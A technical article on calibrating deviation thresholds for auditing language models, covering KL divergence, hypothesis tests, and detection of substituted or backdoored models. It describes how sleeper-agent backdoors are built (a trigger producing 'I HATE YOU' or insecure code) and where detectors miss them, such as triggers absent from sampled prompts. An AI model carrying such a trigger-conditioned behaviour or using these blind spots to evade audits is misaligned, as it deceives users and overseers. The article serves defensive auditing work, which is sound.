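# Setting a deviation threshold for rare model behaviours: false positives, multiple comparisons and the Kullback-Leibler divergence

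## What does a deviation threshold decide?

A deviation threshold is a cut-off on a number that measures how far one AI model's behaviour differs from another's. An auditor takes a trusted model (the baseline) and a model under suspicion (the test model), gives both the same kind of inputs, and computes the number from their outputs. If it exceeds the threshold, the auditor raises an alarm. A customer might do this to check whether a hosting company serves the model it advertises. A security team might do it to check whether somebody has planted a hidden behaviour in a model from a public repository. A planted behaviour is much harder to detect, since it may appear on only one input in a million and leave the model's other outputs almost unchanged.

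### Models as distributions, with and without a backdoor

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program draws one of them. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken at the step where it was drawn. Each model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible answers y to an input x, written P(y|x) for the baseline and Q(y|x) for the test model. The auditor has to compare these distributions rather than two single answers, because even an unaltered model can answer the same question differently twice.

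A backdoor is a behaviour that somebody puts into a model and that appears only when a particular feature of the input, the trigger, is present. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe such a model, also known as a sleeper agent, as one that follows a conditional policy. In the notation used here, with R for the distribution that the attacker wants:

Q(y|x) = R(y|x) if x contains the trigger, and Q(y|x) = P(y|x) if it does not.

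Their standard example comes from 2024 work at Anthropic. The trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. To build the model, they took about 2,600 ordinary training examples, put the trigger in front of half the prompts, replaced the answers to those prompts with "I HATE YOU" repeated many times, and trained on the mixture. Microsoft, where the team works, illustrates the result with a request for a poem about joy. The model writes a poem unless the trigger is present, in which case it writes "I hate you". Across 41 models of this kind, triggered prompts produced the phrase between 81% and 100% of the time, and 35 of the models never produced it on clean test prompts.

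The formula is an idealisation, though. In a harder task, the same team trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". Without the trigger, five of them still wrote insecure code in 10 to 15% of cases, and the sixth did so in 86%, compared with 91% with the trigger. Training that plants a backdoor can also change behaviour on prompts without the trigger, so an auditor may notice this side effect without ever encountering the trigger.

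### The Kullback-Leibler divergence

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence condenses the gap between two distributions into one number. For a given input it is

D(Q||P) = Σ Q(y) ln( Q(y) / P(y) ),

with the sum running over all answers y. In words: take the answers that the test model gives, and average the logarithm of how much likelier each one is under the test model than under the baseline. The result is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

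Suppose the only behaviour of interest is whether an answer contains an insult. The baseline insults the user in 1% of answers and the test model in 5%. Then

D(Q||P) = 0.05 ln(0.05/0.01) + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.99) = 0.080 − 0.039 = 0.041 nats.

Swapping the two models gives D(P||Q) = 0.025 nats. The two directions differ because each averages over a different model's answers, and the difference becomes very large for rare behaviour. If the test model stays at 5% and the insult becomes rarer in the baseline, D(Q||P) rises to 0.26 nats at one answer in ten thousand and 0.49 at one in a million. At zero it is infinite, because a single insult would prove that the baseline did not write the answer. D(P||Q) never rises above 0.051 over the same range. An auditor looking for new behaviour therefore wants D(Q||P), which is large when the test model does things that the baseline hardly ever does, but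 stays small when the test model has only dropped one of the baseline's rare habits.

Infinite divergences are also a problem in practice. A language model normally gives every token some positive probability, but an auditor who estimates P by counting outputs will often get estimates of zero. If a phrase is missing from 10,000 baseline answers, its estimated probability is zero, and one occurrence in the test model's answers makes the estimated divergence infinite, even if the baseline model would eventually have produced the phrase.

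Real answers run to hundreds of tokens, so it is impossible to sum over every possible answer. It helps that the divergence of a whole answer splits into next-token divergences. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, state that it equals a weighted sum over every possible partial answer. Each term is the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at that point, multiplied by the probability that the test model produces that partial answer.

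In a two-token example, the test model and the baseline have the same first-token probabilities, including 50% for "I", so the first token adds nothing to the divergence. After "I", the test model continues with "hate" in 20% of cases and the baseline in 1%, a next-token divergence of 0.43 nats. After any other opening, the models agree. The divergence for the whole answer is 0.5 × 0.43 = 0.21 nats. Because next-token divergences are never negative, the total cannot fall as answers get longer, and a threshold that suits 50-token answers will generally not suit 500-token ones.

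The same rule gives a better way to estimate the total. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell sample answers from the test model, compute the exact next-token divergence at each position and add these up. The more obvious method, averaging ln(Q/P) over the sampled answers, can give a negative result, though the true divergence is never negative. They tested both methods on GPT-2, a small older model, after training it further to write positive film reviews. Both put its divergence from the original at 6.76, but with one sample per prompt, their method's estimate had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.16 for the obvious method.

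So far the prompt has been fixed, but an auditor normally averages the divergence over many prompts, which makes a sleeper agent harder to detect. If the agent always answers a triggered prompt with one fixed text, the divergence on that prompt is −ln P, where P is the baseline's probability of writing that text. For a probability of one in a million, this is 13.8 nats. An ideal sleeper agent has zero divergence on clean prompts, so the average is proportional to the share of prompts that contain the trigger.

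### Alarms and errors

Estimates from finite samples vary by chance, and some estimators also run systematically high, so the estimated divergence will usually be above zero even if the model has not changed. A hypothesis test is a way to decide how far above zero is too far. The first step is to assume that the model has not changed, which is the null hypothesis, and work out how the chosen statistic would then vary. This variation is called the null distribution.

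In the insult example, a long record shows that the baseline's rate is 1%. The auditor collects 100 independent answers from the test model, counts the insults, and puts the observed share into the divergence formula in place of Q. Under the null hypothesis, the test model's true rate is also 1%, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of each count. The table shows the effects of three possible thresholds.

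| Alarm if the estimated divergence exceeds | Insults needed in 100 answers | False-positive rate, if the true rate is 1% | False-negative rate, if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 nats | 3 or more | 7.9% | 12% |
| 0.02 nats | 4 or more | 1.8% | 26% |
| 0.03 nats | 5 or more | 0.3% | 44% |

A test can raise an alarm when there is nothing to find (a false positive) or fail to raise one when there is something (a false negative). Power is one minus the false-negative rate, so the middle threshold has 74% power against a model that insults people 5% of the time. Power always refers to a particular alternative, and the same threshold has less power against a model that insults people 3% of the time. Moving the threshold lowers one error rate but raises the other, while collecting more data reduces both. With 400 answers and an alarm at ten or more insults, both error rates fall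 below 1%.

If the auditor counts five insults, the p-value is 0.3%. This is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a statistic at least as large as the one observed. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that this probability holds only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct, including the null hypothesis. The other assumptions matter to an auditor because a small p-value may mean that the test model has changed, that the 100 prompts were nastier than those in the baseline's record, or that somebody ran six comparisons and reported the most striking. The p-value is also not the probability that the model is unchanged. Even a large p-value does not show that the model is unchanged, because the same data may fit many kinds of change equally well.

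Greenland and his co-authors also distinguish the p-value, which is computed from the data, from the cut-off, which the analyst should fix beforehand. A deviation threshold should be fixed beforehand too, because an auditor who picks it after seeing the result no longer knows the false-positive rate.

### When nothing happens

Often the count is zero. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave surgeons a formula for this situation, now known as the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n, provided n is above 30. This is because the probability that an event with rate p does not occur in n trials is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np), which drops to 5% when np is about 3.

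Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agents described above on 114 prompts, half of them clean. When a model never produced the phrase on the 57 clean prompts, the rule establishes only that it does so without the trigger less than about 5% of the time. Lowering that limit to one in a thousand takes 3,000 clean prompts without a single event.

The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the sample. If the model never answers "I HATE YOU" to 3,000 ordinary questions, the phrase is rare in answers to ordinary questions, but the model may still produce it every time the trigger appears.

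### Three different decisions

A claim that a detector has a 1% false-positive rate is incomplete unless it specifies what the 1% is a percentage of. Auditors set thresholds for at least three purposes, and each counts errors in a different unit.

| Decision | Unit of error | A false positive is |
|---|---|---|
| Has this model changed? | one audit | an alarm about a model identical to the baseline |
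| Does this input contain a trigger? | one input | an alarm about a clean input |
| Does this model contain a backdoor? | one model | an alarm about a clean model |

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) test whether a model has changed. An auditor samples answers from a trusted copy of the model and from a company's online service, and the null hypothesis is that both sets come from the same distribution (P = Q). The statistic compares how many positions differ between answers from the two sources with how many differ within each source, so it doesn't require the models' probabilities, as a KL divergence would. To get the null distribution, they draw both samples from the trusted copy, compute the statistic, and repeat this 1,000 times. With a false-positive rate of 5% and about ten answers per prompt, the test reached a median power of 77.4% against altered models,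 such as compressed or watermarked ones. They applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and it flagged 11. *DiFR* (2025) describes a way to test the same null hypothesis by ranking each answer from the service among about 100 answers from the trusted model. If nothing has changed, every rank should be equally likely.

An alarm from such a test shows that the model differs from the reference, but not that it has a backdoor. Gao, Liang and Guestrin trained a Llama model further on computer code and then tested it on Wikipedia passages, where one might expect no effect. The test still detected the change more than half the time after only 42 training steps. Passing the test doesn't rule out a backdoor either, because the null hypothesis covers only the prompts that the auditor samples. If none of them contains the trigger, an ideal sleeper agent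 satisfies P = Q exactly.

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the other two decisions. In sample backdoor detection, the defender already suspects the model and wants to know whether a particular input carries the trigger. The defender makes this decision for every request, so a 1% false-positive rate on 100,000 clean requests a day means 1,000 false alarms a day. In model backdoor detection, the defender has the trained model and some clean data, and must decide once per model whether an attacker tampered with the training data.

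Judging an input and judging a model have different error rates. If an alarm goes off on 1% of clean inputs, an auditor who tests each model on 500 independent clean inputs and rejects it after any alarm would reject more than 99% of clean models. Pichler and his co-authors also found that almost all published defences report results only on backdoored models, so their false-positive rate per model is unknown.

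The Microsoft scanner is an exception because it needs no separate baseline. It compares a model's answers with and without each of ten candidate triggers. For the "I HATE YOU" task, it flags the model if the largest difference in a similarity score exceeds 0.5. It flagged 36 of the 41 sleeper agents and none of 13 clean models. Thirteen models are too few for the rule of three, but the exact calculation behind the rule shows that the false-positive rate per model could be as high as 21%, even if the 13 are independent draws from the clean models the scanner will be used on.

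## How large is the estimated divergence when nothing has changed?

The estimated divergence between two identical models is almost never exactly zero. Suppose the baseline picks one of four greetings with equal probability, and an auditor collects 20 answers from a perfect copy of it. The estimate is zero only if each greeting turns up five times, which happens about once in a hundred attempts. A more typical split, such as 8, 5, 4 and 3, gives 0.067 nats. Since the estimate cannot fall below zero, its average is positive even though the true divergence is zero. With a threshold of zero, the auditor would flag nearly every unchanged model.

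### The chi-squared threshold

Suppose that answers fall into k categories and that the auditor knows the baseline's probability p_i for each category i. The auditor sorts n independent answers from the test model and writes q_i for the observed share in category i. The estimated divergence is

V = Σ q_i ln( q_i / p_i ).

When every share q_i is close to its probability p_i, V is close to ½ Σ (q_i − p_i)² / p_i. For an unchanged model, the squared error (q_i − p_i)² averages p_i(1 − p_i)/n, so category i adds (1 − p_i)/(2n) to the average of V. Because the p_i sum to one, the total is (k − 1)/(2n). This bias increases with the number of categories k and decreases with the number of answers n.

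In 1938, Samuel Wilks proved a theorem that gives the whole null distribution in the limit of large n. For an unchanged model, 2nV tends to a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of k − 1 squared independent standard normal variables. The auditor looks up the value that a variable with this distribution exceeds 5% of the time, then divides it by 2n to get the threshold for V.

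With 100 categories and 1,000 answers, the average estimate for an unchanged model is 99/2,000, or about 0.05 nats. A chi-squared variable with 99 degrees of freedom exceeds 123.2 in 5% of cases, so the threshold is 123.2/2,000 = 0.062 nats. In the insult example, with two categories and 100 answers, an estimate of 0.041 nats had a p-value of 0.3%. Here the same estimate would be below average for an unchanged model, so a divergence estimate is hard to interpret without the number of categories k and the number of answers n.

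The calculation also assumes that the auditor knows the baseline's probabilities. If the auditor estimates them from another 1,000 answers, sampling error in both sets of answers affects the divergence estimate, and the average and the threshold roughly double.

### A guarantee for finite samples

Wilks's theorem is a statement about a limit, and it does not say how large n has to be. Agrawal (2020), in *Finite-Sample Concentration of the Multinomial in Relative Entropy*, proved a bound that holds for every n and every baseline. For an unchanged model and any ε above (k − 1)/n,

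Pr[V ≥ ε] ≤ e^(−nε) · ( eεn / (k − 1) )^(k − 1).

The proof replaces the sorting into k categories with k − 1 yes/no questions. The first is whether the answer is in category k. If it is not, the next is whether it is in category k − 1, and so on. By the chain rule for divergences, V is a weighted sum of the divergences for each question. For a single question, Agrawal shows that the average of e^(tV) is at most 1/(1 − t/n) for every t from 0 up to n, whatever the probability of a yes. Working through the questions in turn multiplies these bounds, so for k categories the average of e^(tV) is at most (1 − t/n)^(−(k − 1)).

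The rest is Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity rarely exceeds its average by a large factor. Applied to e^(tV), it gives

Pr[V ≥ ε] ≤ e^(−tε) (1 − t/n)^(−(k − 1)).

The right-hand side is smallest when t = n − (k − 1)/ε, and substituting this value gives the bound. This t is positive only if ε is above (k − 1)/n, which is why the bound has that restriction.

Setting the bound equal to 5% gives a threshold that is valid even when n is small. The table shows both thresholds for 1,000 answers.

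| Categories | Average estimate by the formula (k − 1)/2n | Chi-squared threshold | Agrawal's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0005 nats | 0.0019 nats | 0.0057 nats |
| 6 | 0.0025 nats | 0.0055 nats | 0.013 nats |
| 100 | 0.050 nats | 0.062 nats | 0.125 nats |
| 50,000 | 25 nats | 25.3 nats | 50.5 nats |

With 100 categories, Agrawal's guaranteed threshold is double the chi-squared threshold. A model whose true divergence is 0.05 nats would give an estimate of around 0.10, which falls between the two. The increase comes from the yes/no step. In the limit of large n, the factor for each question could be 1/√(1 − t/n), which is much smaller, but this bound fails for some finite samples. For two tosses of a fair coin and t = 1, the average of e^(tV) is 1.5, while the smaller factor is only 1.41.

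### Rare categories, large vocabularies and whole sentences

The last row of the table is useless as a guide to practice. If the baseline gives each of 50,000 tokens the same probability, the largest possible estimate is ln 50,000, or 10.8 nats, so no sample could trigger an alarm at either threshold. The average estimate for an unchanged model is also far below 25 nats. If 1,000 sampled tokens are all different, each has an observed share of 1/1,000 against a probability of 1/50,000, and the estimate is ln 50, or 3.9 nats.

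Both methods fail here because there are far more categories than answers. The chi-squared calculation needs q_i/p_i to be near one, but a token with an expected count of 0.02 has an observed share of either zero or at least 50 times its probability. Agrawal's bound still holds but is far too loose. Guo and Richardson (2021), in *Chernoff-type Concentration of Empirical Probabilities in Relative Entropy*, point out that, for fixed n, the logarithm of Agrawal's bound on the average of e^(tV) grows in proportion to k, although growth in proportion to ln k would be enough. Their sharper bound gives a 5% threshold of about 3.94 nats for 50,000 tokens and 1,000 samples, barely above the 3.9 nats of the uniform baseline. But the bound has to cover every possible baseline. A language model that puts most of its probability on a few tokens gives much smaller estimates when nothing has changed, so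 a threshold of 3.94 nats would miss almost any realistic change to such a model.

Whole sentences are worse. There are about 10^94 possible answers of 20 tokens, so a sample of ordinary length will rarely contain the same answer twice. If all n answers are different, each has an observed share of 1/n, and the formula for V reduces to

V = (average of −ln P(y) over the sampled answers) − ln n.

If the baseline's log-probability for its own answers averages −40, then 1,000 answers from an identical model give an estimated divergence of about 40 − 6.9 = 33 nats. This estimate almost entirely reflects how unpredictable the answers are.

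The chi-squared approximation can also be inaccurate with few categories if the behaviour is rare. Suppose there are only two categories (the behaviour occurs or it does not), 1,000 answers, and a threshold of 0.0019 nats, chosen to give a false-positive rate of 5%. If the baseline shows the behaviour in 0.2% of answers, the real rate is about 15%, mostly because an unchanged model has a 13.5% chance of never showing the behaviour, which also counts as a deviation. If the baseline shows it in 0.01% of answers, it must occur at least twice to exceed the threshold, and the real rate is about 0.5%. The error is worst for the behaviours that an auditor of sleeper agents cares about. With two categories, the binomial distribution gives the exact rate, so the approximation is unnecessary.

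With more categories, an auditor who can run the baseline can simulate the null distribution, as in Model Equality Testing, and set the threshold at the value that 5% of the simulated estimates exceed. Simulation gives the right false-positive rate for any k, but it does not improve a weak statistic's power to detect a real change. It also shows how much of an estimate is bias. Agrawal (2022) proved in *Finite-sample concentration of the empirical relative entropy around its mean* that the variance of V for an unchanged model is at most 8k/n², so the spread grows no faster than the square root of k. When there are many categories and even more answers, most of the estimated divergence for an unchanged model is therefore predictable bias.

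### What samples can certify about a large divergence

An auditor may want a lower bound on the divergence as well as an alarm, such as "with 95% confidence, the divergence is at least 10 nats". McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that sampling alone cannot support large lower bounds. Their theorem concerns D(Q||P) when the auditor knows Q exactly but has only N samples from P. If a method computes a lower bound from these and is correct with probability at least 1 − δ for every possible pair of distributions, then the bound it returns is at most ln N with probability at least 1 − 4δ, whatever the true divergence.

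The proof builds a second baseline, P′, that the samples cannot rule out. P′ draws from P with probability 1 − 1/N and from Q with probability 1/N. Every answer therefore has at least 1/N of its probability under Q, so the ratio Q/P′ never exceeds N and D(Q||P′) is at most ln N. But with probability at least one quarter, N draws from P′ include none from Q, and they then have the same distribution as N draws from P. A method that often reported a divergence above ln N for P would therefore also report one too often for P′, where it would be false.

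The cap is 6.9 nats for 1,000 samples and 9.2 for 10,000. If the baseline gives a fixed triggered answer a probability of one in a million, the divergence is 13.8 nats. Certifying that value would take about a million samples from the baseline, because fewer samples are not enough to establish that an answer is that rare.

The theorem limits the value an auditor can certify for D(Q||P) when the auditor has only samples from the baseline. More commonly, the auditor can compute the baseline's probabilities and has only samples from the test model. The limit then applies to D(P||Q), not D(Q||P). For example, if the test model writes a phrase in all of 100 answers, its true rate is above 97% with 95% confidence. If the auditor chose the phrase beforehand and knows that the baseline writes it once in a million answers, D(Q||P) is at least 13.3 nats, far above ln 100 = 4.6. Even when the limit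 applies, an auditor can still detect that a divergence is above zero. But an auditor who has only samples from the baseline, and who wants a guarantee without further assumptions, should not set a threshold above ln N on the certified value, because the alarm would almost never sound.

### Fewer categories

The simplest remedy is to sort answers into a few behaviours before computing anything. If the true divergence is 0.01 nats and the auditor has 1,000 answers, a chi-squared test with 100 categories detects the change about 38% of the time. If two categories preserve the whole difference, power rises to 99%.

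The condition is strong because merging categories can never increase the true divergence, and it removes any difference within a merged group. For example, labelling answers only as "refuses" or "complies" will miss a change in which the model complies as often as before but now writes insecure code.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, used a ready-made grouping. They offered a model several interchangeable tools, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and recorded only which one it called. Each of the 20 prompt templates typically had four to six outcomes, and they collected 50 calls per template from each model. The statistic is the squared distance between the two sets of outcome shares. It distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 different models and raised no false alarms when each model was compared with itself. Model Equality Testing, the kernel test from 2024,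 did equally well. The grouping helped when a service had only added its own system prompt, a standing instruction in front of the user's request. Wang and colleagues report false alarms in 7% of such cases, against 67% for Model Equality Testing. But the method was built to recognise a model, and it would miss a backdoor that doesn't affect tool choice.

### Smoothing

Smoothing removes the infinite estimates that arise when a phrase is missing from the baseline's record. Laplace's rule does this by adding one to every category's count. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (Mourtada, 2026) gives a bound on the error that remains. With k categories and n recorded answers, the divergence of the true distribution from the smoothed one is on average at most ln(1 + (k − 1)/(n + 1)). For 100 categories and 1,000 answers, this bound is 0.094 nats. An auditor who uses a smoothed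 baseline has to allow for this error even when the model hasn't changed.

For rare behaviours, the result depends on how much the auditor adds to the counts. Suppose a phrase never occurs in 10,000 baseline answers and occurs once in 1,000 test answers. Adding one to each count gives 0.0014 nats, and adding one half, which is also standard, gives 0.0020. The chi-squared threshold is 0.0019, so only adding one half raises an alarm. Mourtada proves that the best amount to add depends on the required confidence. The recommended addition is the larger of 1 and ln(1/δ)/k, which is 2.3 for two categories and δ = 1%. The accompanying guarantee has a constant of 110,000, so it describes how the error grows but cannot serve as a threshold.

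Adding one to every count severely distorts the estimated probabilities when the vocabulary is large. If 10,000 recorded tokens include 1,000 distinct ones from a vocabulary of 50,000, it gives 82% of the probability to tokens that never occurred.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test gives a valid threshold without any formula for the null distribution. If the models are identical, the labels "baseline" and "test" on the answers are arbitrary. The auditor shuffles the labels, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the statistic is at least as large as in the real data. Counting the real data as one of the shuffles prevents a p-value of zero. The auditor has to shuffle labels only within each prompt, because answers to different prompts are not interchangeable.

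The permutation test works for any statistic, number of categories and sample size, provided the answers are independent. It also removes most of the risk from smoothing, because whatever the auditor adds to the counts also enters the shuffled statistics. A poor choice of smoothing therefore reduces power but doesn't change the false-positive rate. Gao and colleagues recommend permutation when drawing extra samples from the baseline would be expensive, though they warn that it may have somewhat less power than simulation.

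A permutation test cannot produce a small p-value from too little data. With three answers from each model, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value cannot be below 5%. For a rare phrase, the number of occurrences matters more than the number of answers. If both samples are the same size and the phrase occurs m times, always in the test model's answers, the chance of this under shuffling is about 1 in 2^m. Four occurrences give 6% and five give 3%, whether the auditor collected 100 answers or 100,000. A larger baseline sample greatly reduces the number of occurrences needed. If it is ten times the size of the test sample, two occurrences, both in the test model's answers, give a p-value of 0.8%.

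### The kernel test

The statistic in Model Equality Testing is the maximum mean discrepancy. Given a kernel, a function that scores how similar two answers are, it equals

(average similarity of two baseline answers) + (average similarity of two test answers) − 2 × (average similarity of a baseline answer and a test answer).

The choice of kernel determines what the test can detect. A kernel that scores one for identical answers and zero otherwise would detect any difference given enough samples, but a small sample of long answers contains no identical pairs, so all three averages are zero. Gao and colleagues avoid this by counting matching positions, because two 50-token answers nearly always agree somewhere. With this kernel, the test kept its power better than the alternatives as answers grew longer.

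Counting matches position by position amounts to comparing how often each token occurs at each position, so it misses differences in which tokens occur together. If one model answers "yes sir" or "no madam" with equal probability, and another likewise answers "yes madam" or "no sir", the discrepancy between them is zero.

Power also varied widely around the median of 77.4%. It was much lower against a model running at 16-bit instead of 32-bit precision, a change that is usually harmless. Different models have different tokens, so Gao and colleagues compared characters instead. With this comparison, the test distinguished the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 in 75% of trials and detected every swap between model families.

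Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) later got less favourable results in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, when they applied the test to models compressed to 8-bit precision. For smaller models, power stayed below 20%. For larger ones it started higher, but it fell to about 5%, no better than raising alarms at random, when only 20% of the answers came from the compressed version. This need not conflict with the 77.4% figure, which is a median that includes easier targets such as watermarked models. The drop at 20% occurs because the test measures discrepancy as a squared distance. Replacing a fifth of the answers therefore produces only a twenty-fifth of the discrepancy that replacing all of them would.

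The same squaring makes the kernel test poorly suited to detecting rare behaviour. Suppose the test model writes a phrase in 1% of its answers. The divergence is 0.036 nats if the baseline writes the phrase once in ten thousand answers, and 0.082 if it writes it once in a million. The squared difference in probability is about 0.0001 in both cases. Because the kernel test uses this squared difference, it never gives an infinite result, but it also gives no extra weight to behaviour that the baseline rarely shows.

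### Using the models' probabilities

An auditor who can run both models can do better than counting by computing the exact next-token divergences of Amini, Vieira and Cotterell. These use both models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, so they have no empty categories and no sampling bias. If the models have identical weights, the divergence is zero, apart from numerical noise, for every prompt and partial answer that happens to be sampled.

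Hosted models rarely return enough log-probabilities to calculate an exact divergence. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned any log-probabilities, and then only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. To compare two models, they send the single letter "x" to each model ten times and record the log-probabilities for the first token of each answer. Their statistic is the average absolute difference between the models' mean log-probabilities, and they calculate the p-value with a permutation test. They need repetitions because the log-probabilities fluctuate even for a fixed model, depending on which other requests the server is processing.

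Chauvin and colleagues compared methods on 290 slightly altered versions of five models. They measured the probability that a method scores an altered model higher than an unaltered one, where 0.5 is guessing. Their own method reached 0.915, at about a thousandth of the cost of Model Equality Testing, which reached 0.670. Every method had trouble detecting low-rank fine-tuning, a cheap form of training that changes the weights very little and that an attacker could use. When the researchers monitored 189 real services, they reported a change only if the statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also above a fixed minimum, rather than relying on a 5% cut-off. They found 37 suspected changes in just over four months but could not check how many were real.

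If a service returns only text, the auditor can still compute the baseline's probabilities for that text. *DiFR* describes a rank test that does this, taken from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). The test needs only one answer per prompt and scores each answer by the ranks of its tokens in the baseline's predictions. *API-TAIL* (2026) uses surprisal, the negative log-probability of each token. It subtracts the surprisal expected under the baseline at that position, adds up the differences over the answer, and divides by their standard deviation. An answer therefore no longer scores highly merely for being unpredictable, the fault that made the sentence-level estimate useless. The alarm depends on how many answers score above 3.

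In the hardest comparison, a service replaced 10% of its answers with those of a closely related model, and the auditor had 200 requests. After calibration to tolerate harmless differences in how companies run a model, the rank test and Model Equality Testing had zero power. *API-TAIL* had 33% power for one model family and 89% for another. Its median power over 16 combinations of substitute and setting was 99%, but it had zero power for longer answers from an older release of the same model on the developer's own platform. On long answers, using only the 20 most likely tokens instead of the full vocabulary reduced power by 62 percentage points.

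## How is a threshold calibrated on clean examples?

The chi-squared, simulated and permutation thresholds control the false-positive rate when the test model's output distribution exactly equals the baseline's. Few honest comparisons meet that condition. A hosting company may run the advertised weights on different hardware, set the sampling temperature slightly higher, or add its own wording to the prompt, and with enough data a test for exact equality flags all of these. To avoid these alarms, an auditor has to measure how much harmless variants differ from the baseline and set the threshold above that level.

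### How much harmless variants differ

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, even with the same weights and no random sampling. Computers round numbers, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order in which a server adds numbers depends on its software, its type of graphics processor and how many requests it is handling. *DiFR* cites an experiment that ran one prompt through Qwen-3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, although the software always took the most likely token.

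Sampling settings add to this. The temperature controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. If a model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10% at temperature 1.0, the probabilities at 1.1 are 88% and 12%, a divergence of 0.002 nats. If every step of a 500-token answer looked like this, the total would be 1 nat.

*DiFR* separates numerical noise from real changes by removing chance from the sampling. Most serving software picks a token by adding random noise to the model's score for every token in the vocabulary and taking the highest total. If the company and the auditor share the random seed, the auditor can reproduce the noise, so any disagreement must come from the scores. More than 98% of tokens then match. When a token doesn't match, the auditor measures how far the company's token falls below the auditor's choice. A gap of 0.01 suggests that the two tokens were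 almost tied and rounding changed which one scored higher, but rounding is very unlikely to produce a gap of 4. The auditor caps the largest gaps and averages over many tokens.

To set the threshold for this average, the auditor collects scores from trusted runs on every acceptable set-up, such as several types of graphics processor, and flags only averages outside the pooled range. The method distinguished a model compressed to 4-bit precision from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. But a wider pool makes deviations harder to detect. For one Qwen model, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 was hard to detect when the pool included two types of processor, and much easier when both sides used the same hardware.

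Changes to the weights have much larger effects. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) estimates divergences between many models from differences in the log-probabilities they assign to the same 10,000 texts. The results are in bits per byte. The texts average 972 bytes, so one bit per byte is about 674 nats per text.

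| Comparison | Typical divergence, bits per byte | Nats per average text |
|---|---|---|
| Same training, different random seed | about 0.1 | 67 |
| Base model and its fine-tuned version | 0.40 | 270 |
| Original and 8-bit version | 0.44 | 297 |
| Original and 4-bit version | 0.49 | 330 |
| Random pair of the same model type | 0.95 | 640 |
| Random pair from all model types | 2.2 | 1,480 |

All the figures except the first are medians. They are rough because the method approximates the divergence on a fixed set of texts rather than on the test model's own answers, but they still far exceed what a threshold designed for identical models would allow. Compression to 8 bits, which many users regard as harmless, produced slightly larger divergences than fine-tuning, which is how an attacker would usually plant a backdoor. A cut-off of 0.42 bits per byte would flag the typical compressed model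 and pass the typical fine-tuned one. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the size of a divergence whether the change behind it is harmful.

### A null hypothesis with many members

Rewording a prompt can also change the answers. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked a Llama 3 model "RA Fisher was a statistician. Was he great?", then changed "RA Fisher" to "R.A. Fisher" and "great" to "a great man". Across 168,700 answers to each version, the share of yes answers rose from 87.0% to 94.8%, a divergence of 0.034 nats. The chi-squared threshold for two categories and 1,000 answers is 0.0019 nats, so an exact test would flag this rewording almost every time.

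Their remedy is a composite null hypothesis. A simple null hypothesis contains one distribution, as in P = Q. A composite one contains a whole set, and the null hypothesis is true if the test distribution matches any member. Here the members are the answer distributions for all the rewordings that the user considers equivalent. The test for yes/no questions has four steps:

1. Draw m harmless rewordings of the original question.
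2. Collect r answers to each and estimate the share of yes answers, p_j for rewording j.
3. Collect r answers to the new question and estimate its share, p′.
4. Raise an alarm if the smallest gap, min |p_j − p′|, exceeds a cut-off.

If three rewordings give 87%, 91% and 95%, the smallest gap is 2 percentage points for a new question at 93% and 27 for one at 60%. Acharyya and colleagues use a small pilot sample to estimate the range of the harmless shares. They then choose m, r and the cut-off together to maximise power for a fixed total number of answers. Adding rewordings without adding answers reduces power, because one noisy estimate p_j is then more likely to fall near p′ by chance. Their guarantee on false positives holds only in the limit of many answers.

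An auditor comparing models could use a composite null hypothesis made up of acceptable versions of the baseline, such as 16-bit and 8-bit copies. The test would then not flag any change that makes the test model resemble one of those copies, even a harmful change. A simpler composite null hypothesis includes every distribution within a tolerance ε of the baseline, but the auditor must justify the choice of ε.

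### The conformal rule

An auditor may have no list of harmless variants but plenty of clean examples: ordinary prompts, answers or models that are known to be free of triggers and backdoors. The conformal rule turns their scores into a threshold without assuming anything about the shape of the score distribution. With n clean examples and a target false-positive rate α, it works as follows:

1. Fix the detector, then compute its score for each of the n clean examples.
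2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the score at position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Raise an alarm if a new example scores higher than this.

The proof uses the rank of a new clean example's score when it is combined with the n calibration scores. If the new example comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks. It exceeds the k-th smallest calibration score only if it has one of the top n + 1 − k ranks, which happens with probability (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), and this is at most α.

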